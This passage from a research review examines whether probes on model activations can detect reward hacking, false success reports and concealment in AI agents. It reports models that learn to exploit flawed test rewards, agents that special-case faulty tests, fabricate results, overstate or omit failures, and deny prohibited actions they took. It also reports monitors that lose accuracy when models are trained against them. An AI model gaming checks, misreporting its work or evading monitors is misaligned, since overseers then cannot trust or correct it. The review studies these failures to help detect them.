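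At regular points in training, the researchers showed a model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the evaluator would accept it, and how a wrong solution might pass. Two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers call the combined ability PRIME, after the paper's title. In their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the parts of this ability appeared one after another.

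| Development | Training step in the replies | Training step in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicts whether the evaluator will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Identifies a flaw that a wrong solution could exploit | 103 | 96 |
| Hacks in at least 25% of attempts | 164 | – |

The model became better at telling real success from apparent success while learning to exploit the difference. At step 40, when it reasoned about known hacks, it treated them as correct solutions 82% of the time and acknowledged that they were wrong 11% of the time. At step 200, those rates were 14% and 74%.

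The replies also predicted later hacking. The share of known hacks for which a model scored at least 4 on all three questions passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Checkpoints that were hacking less than 5% of the time would have looked similar to an overseer who watched only behaviour, but twenty steps later those with low PRIME scores had a hack rate of 5%, while those with high scores had reached 37%.

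This forecast comes from questions, not activations. Separate difference-in-means directions predicted whether the judges would give a reply a high score, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The activation signal appeared a few steps earlier than the replies did, but the researchers built the directions from a checkpoint at step 200 and applied them to earlier checkpoints. An overseer would not have had those directions during the first 200 steps, so this small lead may not be available in practice.

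When the researchers switched to rewards from the complete tests at step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Good behaviour under the corrected reward therefore did not mean that the model had lost the ability to exploit the flawed one.

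Beigi and colleagues also removed the three directions from the activations, which lowered hacking by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved (from 0.61 to 0.59). This is evidence that the model uses the information in those directions. But removing them also increased ordinary failures and reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, so it is an imprecise way to prevent hacking.

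### Frozen readers, audits and fresh labels

"Frozen" can mean two things. A frozen probe on a changing policy keeps its own weights, but the activations it reads can shift. A frozen reader is a complete, separate model that processes the policy's text and whose weights never change. As *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) points out, a policy cannot raise a reward from a probe on a frozen reader by shifting its own activations, because the probe reads the other model's activations.

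Prasad and colleagues used reward probes that read a frozen model in this way. After training, the probes chose among responses equally well whether they read the frozen model's activations or the trained policy's. The researchers warn that more optimisation could change this. The protection also has a drawback, because the frozen model is in effect an external judge and receives only the text that the trained policy writes.

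Another option is to keep one probe out of training and use it only for audits. Prasad and colleagues did this with the probes that find false claims, and the probes remained useful. On the trained policy's own text, with corrections inserted as it wrote, 85% of their alarms were right, but they caught only 56% of false claims.

A held-out monitor also isn't necessarily independent of the one used in training. In three of Wong and colleagues' training runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, presumably because they had similar weaknesses. Internal probes can also lose accuracy together. When Fel and colleagues passed gradients through a probe at layer 19, original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards, so an audit probe at another of those layers would have been affected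 too.

Auditing also loses its independence if developers act on the results. Suppose they train 20 policies and release the one with the best audit score. They have selected for a policy that scores well on the audit probe, even though they trained none of the policies against it.

When training changes a model's activations, the probe can be retrained on the new ones, and this worked in most of the experiments here. Retraining the probe after training is safer than doing it often during training. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction that carried some unwanted information and let training continue. When they did this at least every ten steps, linear probes recovered almost none of the information, but a nonlinear probe still recovered it almost perfectly. They saw little sign of this in the harmfulness experiment, where a nonlinear probe's AUROC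 was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends validating a probe at its actual alarm threshold after every update to the model.

Overseers need fresh labels from the new policy's runs to find new kinds of failure, but successful training makes examples of the targeted behavior scarce. If a policy opens a prohibited file in 0.4% of runs, collecting 50 examples takes about 12,500 runs. For a success probe, ordinary failures would be easier to find, but failures that the probe and the training reward both accept would be hard to find. Overseers would need to sample accepted runs and check them independently, for example with tests that the policy has never trained on.

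## Do agents report the failures that their activations reveal?

Agents' reports often leave out failures that a probe can detect or that the agents describe correctly when asked. But few of the published cases are clearly lies, and a probe that detects a failure cannot by itself show that the agent is hiding it.

A false success report can have three causes. The agent may miss the failure, in which case its activations contain no evidence of it. It may register the failure but rely on a written record, such as its own log, in which the step is marked as successful. Or it may register the failure and conceal it, which is the only case of deception. A success probe can help an overseer recognise a missed failure, because the probe should find no sign of failure. But it can't distinguish the other two cases, because the activations contain evidence of failure in both.

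Agents seem most likely to miss a failure when the misleading evidence looks plausible. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents fabricated results 35.2% of the time when a faulty tool returned partial data, but 16.0% when it returned a denial with the same structure. Having a second agent check the first one's work cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when a tool had partly succeeded. These results describe only what the agents did, so some of them may still have represented internally that data were missing.

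### When the log outweighs the screen

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of models registering a failure and then overriding it. They studied decision models, which choose an agent's next action from its goal, log and current surroundings without writing any reasoning. They built five versions of each of 1,235 decision points, varying whether the last action had worked, whether the log listed it, and whether the log contained a claim of success.

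On phone screens, showing the model decider-4b that the action had worked multiplied its probability of declaring the task complete by about 1.05. Listing the attempt in the log multiplied it by about 3, and adding a claim of success multiplied it by a further 2.2. Across four models and three settings, something in the log always had a larger average effect than the actual outcome.

| Setting | Models continued or finished after a failed step logged as a success | AUROC of the model's own score | AUROC of a probe |
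|---|---|---|---|
| Phone screens | 84–96% | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 53–100% | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80–97% | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |

The AUROC columns cover only the three models with open weights, and only cases in which the log claims success. On phone screens, the probes beat the models' own scores by 0.16 to 0.24. On the full set of phone cases, the same models' probes scored 0.77 to 0.80, while a classifier that read only the screen's text scored 0.59. In WebShop and ALFWorld, a text classifier matched the probes' perfect scores, so those scores show only that the models disregarded plain evidence.

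In ALFWorld, decider-4b's own score separated failed steps from working ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the model still moved on after 90% of the failed steps that were logged as successes. Its score dropped after a failure, but usually not enough to change the decision. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model judging logical arguments always answered "yes" and so was right exactly half the time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions at 0.96, while the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated them at 0.887. Overseers can therefore get some of what looks like hidden knowledge from output probabilities, without access to activations.

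Activation patching suggests how the log outweighs the screen. In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, copying activations at layer 24 restored 60% of the screen's effect on the phone decision but only 25% of the effect of the log's success claim. By layer 30, the claim's share had risen to 62%. This late rise could produce the error without any concealment. The bias was also present before these networks were trained as decision models. In the base model underlying decider-4b, a success claim raised the log probability of finishing by 0.51, while the real outcome raised it by just 0.02.

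These models choose actions and do not write reports, but they can rely on a log that contains a false report. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to summarise phone actions that had failed, showing it screens from before and after each action that were identical. The model later judged that 78 of its 200 summaries had claimed success, though no person checked its judgments. Decision models given one of these false summaries declared the task complete in 77% to 94% of cases, compared with 26% to 48% when the summary was honest.

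The researchers then used the probe to block decisions to finish or move on when the probe indicated that the last step had failed. They made 30% of actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop, and a higher share in a phone simulator.

| Success rate of live agents | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Probe decides when to veto | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
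| Random vetoes at a similar rate | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |

The probe was the only method that helped in all three settings, but in ALFWorld random vetoes did nearly as well. About 80% of the decisions that the probe checked there followed a real failure, so retrying was almost always right. Asking the model worked as well as the probe except in WebShop. The probe also needed training on the live agent's own runs. When the researchers trained it on WebShop cases they had constructed instead, it vetoed 95% of purchases and the success rate fell to 2.5%.

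Registering an error is also different from registering that the task has failed. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put errors into chains of arithmetic and found that probes detected the corrupted context almost perfectly but were uninformative about whether the final answer would be right. An agent whose activations contain evidence of an error might therefore still finish the task and report success truthfully.

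### How much the reports leave out

A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much someone who reads only an agent's reports learns about what happened during a run. The agents worked on 37 software issues in four stages, the last of which was to assess the remaining risks. After each stage, the researchers extracted facts from the full record, such as failed attempts and workarounds, and turned them into questions.

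The agents answered 93.6% of the 4,799 questions correctly when asked directly. A separate model answered 92.7% correctly from the full record, but only 52.0% from the reports alone. The gap was smaller but still large at the end of 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, where the model answered 91.9% correctly from the full record and 57.1% from the reports.

In one run, an agent working on Django found a compatibility risk in its change. With certain custom user models, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. The agent's progress reports did not convey this risk, so a reader would have had no reason to ask about it. More often, reports mentioned an event but gave too little detail. Two annotators estimated that insufficient detail accounted for 55% and 59% of the missing information, and unmentioned events for 42% and 34%. Adding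 only a mention of an event did not help readers answer questions about it, but adding evidence from the record raised their accuracy by 19 percentage points.

Much of the 41-point gap probably comes from brevity rather than dishonesty. The researchers drew the questions from the full record, and a useful report has to leave most of that record out. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at the same length, accuracy rose by only about eight points. But the reports also left out important facts, since the gap was still 36 points on questions that two models both considered relevant to supervising the work.

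The 93.6% figure also doesn't show that the agents were introspecting, because each agent still had its run in its context and could read the answer there. Asking an agent directly helps an overseer because it takes less work than using a probe and works with closed models, but it is difficult to know what to ask.

Yang and colleagues' annotators found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of work reports. The team also analysed 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after developers challenged them. A claim could belong to more than one category.

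| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as deployed and healthy when the health check covered an older version |

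In many of these cases, the agent had done real work but overstated the results. One agent tested a plugin with a mock client, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the real program would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. This looks more like a missed failure than a concealed one, but the study has no activations that could confirm this. The sample also leaves out any false claim that the user never noticed or the agent never admitted, so it would not include successful concealment.

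A judge with the full record can catch most of these claims. On 2,356 claims from ordinary reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model, asked only to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 93.06% across faithful and unfaithful claims for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the simpler request. Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations and their detector may share errors. They also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach the agents to evade it, as happened with several of the monitors in the previous section.

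Judges do worse when they trust the agent's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, agents that explicitly signaled completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. False success was more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed completion after little exploration. This again suggests that many of them had missed the failure.

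### Silence and concealment

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tried to collect hidden failures and study the activations behind them, but found none to study. Qwen3.5-4B attempted 36 programming tasks with contradictory tests, so no honest solution could pass. It had to submit either "done" or "not done" with a report. It admitted failure in 23 runs, and in the other 13 it submitted "done" but disclosed the problem. With no hidden failures in 36 runs, the true rate is probably below about 8% for this model and these tasks.

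The pilot also shows how easily one can mistake an honest report for a lie. A label based only on the agent's actions marked nine runs as false claims of completion. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. A deception probe trained on such labels would have learned to treat these nine honest reports as deceptive.

Ghosh then tested three larger Claude models on tasks where one altered test, or a pair of conflicting tests, meant that a model could pass only by cheating. The models cheated 55 times, always by writing special-case code to fit the faulty test. They disclosed the special case all 55 times when asked for a final report, though the request invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know. Before that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had disclosed it in none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they had written no visible text.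 In another pilot, which required a written report, Sonnet began five of 40 runs by writing a program and reporting that it had passed the tests, before running any. It corrected all five reports once the tests failed.

The best evidence of concealment comes from *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), which tested four open models on tasks where a single fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether an action was allowed. Some agents read the fact, took the prohibited action anyway, and then asked for permission as though they had not yet acted. When refused, they reported that they had been unable to complete the action. After violations by agents that had read the fact, 5% and 7% of reports were false for two of the models, and 46% and 71% for the other two. These false reports usually deny an action instead of claiming a success, but the same three explanations apply.

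Fayyazi and colleagues argue that the agents misreported knowingly, because the facts were in their context. When the researchers inserted a true log of the agent's actions before the report, false reports after such permission requests fell only from 80% to 71%, so a wrong log is an unlikely cause. However, the refusal remained in the context, and it suggests that the action never happened. A model that gave the refusal more weight than the log would write the same false report without intending to deceive, much as the decision models gave a log more weight than a screen.

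A probe applied just before the report predicted whether the report would be false, with an AUROC of 0.745 among runs of the same task type and model. Across all versions of the prompt, a trained text classifier did slightly better (0.79, against 0.72 for the probe). But when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the probe scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a model that read the reasoning. The researchers trained the probe on reports labelled true or false, so an overseer can't use it to determine why a report is false.

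Fayyazi and colleagues also used a probe to measure whether each model represented the decisive fact when it broke the rule. Their index was 0.94 for Muse, 0.81 for Qwen3.8, 0.69 for Gemma-4 and 0.03 for gpt-oss. A prompt intended to make reports more honest helped more in models with a higher index, and it made gpt-oss's reports worse. Four models are too few to establish the relationship, but it makes sense, because asking an agent to report a fact can only help if the agent has registered it.

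One way to look for concealment is to remove the incentive for it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of three criteria for belief. The paper counts a model as believing a statement if its context contains clear evidence for the statement, if it asserts the statement once the pressure to deny it is gone, or if training instilled it. The context criterion can't separate concealment from reliance on a wrong log. If a decision model relies on its log over a screen showing "Off", its context still contains clear evidence of the failure, so its false claim would count as a knowing falsehood.

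Removing the pressure is more informative, because an agent misled by its log should still make the same claim without it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) made this comparison with agents that had to write a research report from empty or inadequate data. They fabricated data without disclosing it in 13 of 63 runs when the prompt pressed them to complete the task, and in two runs when it didn't. The pressure clearly mattered, although removing it might also have made the agents check the data more carefully.

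*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that deception probes caught 96% to 100% of one model's lies but missed a model trained to believe its false claims. An agent that has missed a bug also believes its false report of success, so a deception probe would probably not flag it. Such probes are also hard to evaluate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether role-play should count as knowingly saying something false, or whether a model's beliefs stay the same across contexts.

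### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system that honestly reports its beliefs, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe.

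Training agents to report the failures they represent is hard because two kinds of model can behave identically during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses Christiano and colleagues' terms to distinguish a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the available evidence. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for correctly saying whether its program works, and they check its answers with tests. If the tests catch every bug in the training data, both models give the same answers and earn the same reward. If a later program contains a bug that the tests miss, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator says the program works.

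Friedl and colleagues proved that training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator even if every evaluation during training was correct. Their theorem applies to training strategies that depend only on behaviour and do not favour one fully capable agent over another. It shows that such strategies can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't cover methods that use activations, which is one reason to be interested in probes.

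The labels used to train probes can be similarly ambiguous, however. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a task in which a model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with the ally, the true answer is always the prescribed answer, so the probe may have learned either. In conversations with the rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1, and a score of 0.1 for truth means a score of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. An overseer who saw only the 0.1 might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

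### Success, or the appearance of success?

A success probe can likewise confuse a task that succeeded with one that only looks successful. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this problem. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements of an outcome so that they indicate success when the outcome did not occur. In the simplest dataset, short programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a vault, and three measurements check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock in its place, and overwrite the functions that report shine and name.

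Let y be 1 if the diamond is still there, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the measurements, each 1 if it indicates a diamond. The researchers had a trusted set of simple programs without tampering, where

y = 1 exactly when m₁ = m₂ = m₃ = 1.

In a larger, untrusted set, some programs were "fake positives", meaning that all three measurements were 1 but y was 0. The detector could use the measurements from both sets but not y from the untrusted set. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, which ensured that its activations represented whether all three would be positive. A probe trained on the trusted set could score perfectly there by reading only that information, but it would then accept every fake positive.

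They tried several solutions to this problem. One was to train a probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests something like tampering. Another was to remove the direction for "all measurements positive" from the activations before training a probe on the trusted set. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. In stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target, the probe trained on disagreements did best, but it scored far below a detector trained on the true outcomes, which was nearly perfect. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On the task closest to ordinary coding, judging whether a function is correct from its code and test cases, none of the methods improved much on the baselines.

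The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of letting a model learn it. Today's coding agents produce the same problem unprompted. All 55 cheats Ghosh collected passed the visible tests, so labels taken from those tests would have marked every one as a success. Ghosh knew they were cheats only because no honest solution could have passed. In most real work an honest solution can pass, so passing the tests doesn't show whether the agent cheated.

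Researchers have since tried two broad approaches. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with a range of evaluators, telling it how reliable each one is, and then asking it in deployment to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The last step is uncertain because no evaluator in training is ideal, so the model has to extrapolate.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained probes mainly on falsehoods that anyone can identify from the conversation, then tested whether the probes also work when the conversation doesn't show whether the model is lying. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. Their probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. This is good evidence that a probe trained on easily labeled cases can work on cases that are hard to label, at least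 for a goal that researchers instilled through training. A similar experiment on a success probe would use pairs of runs that pass the same tests and end with the same report, but in which only one of the two programs works.
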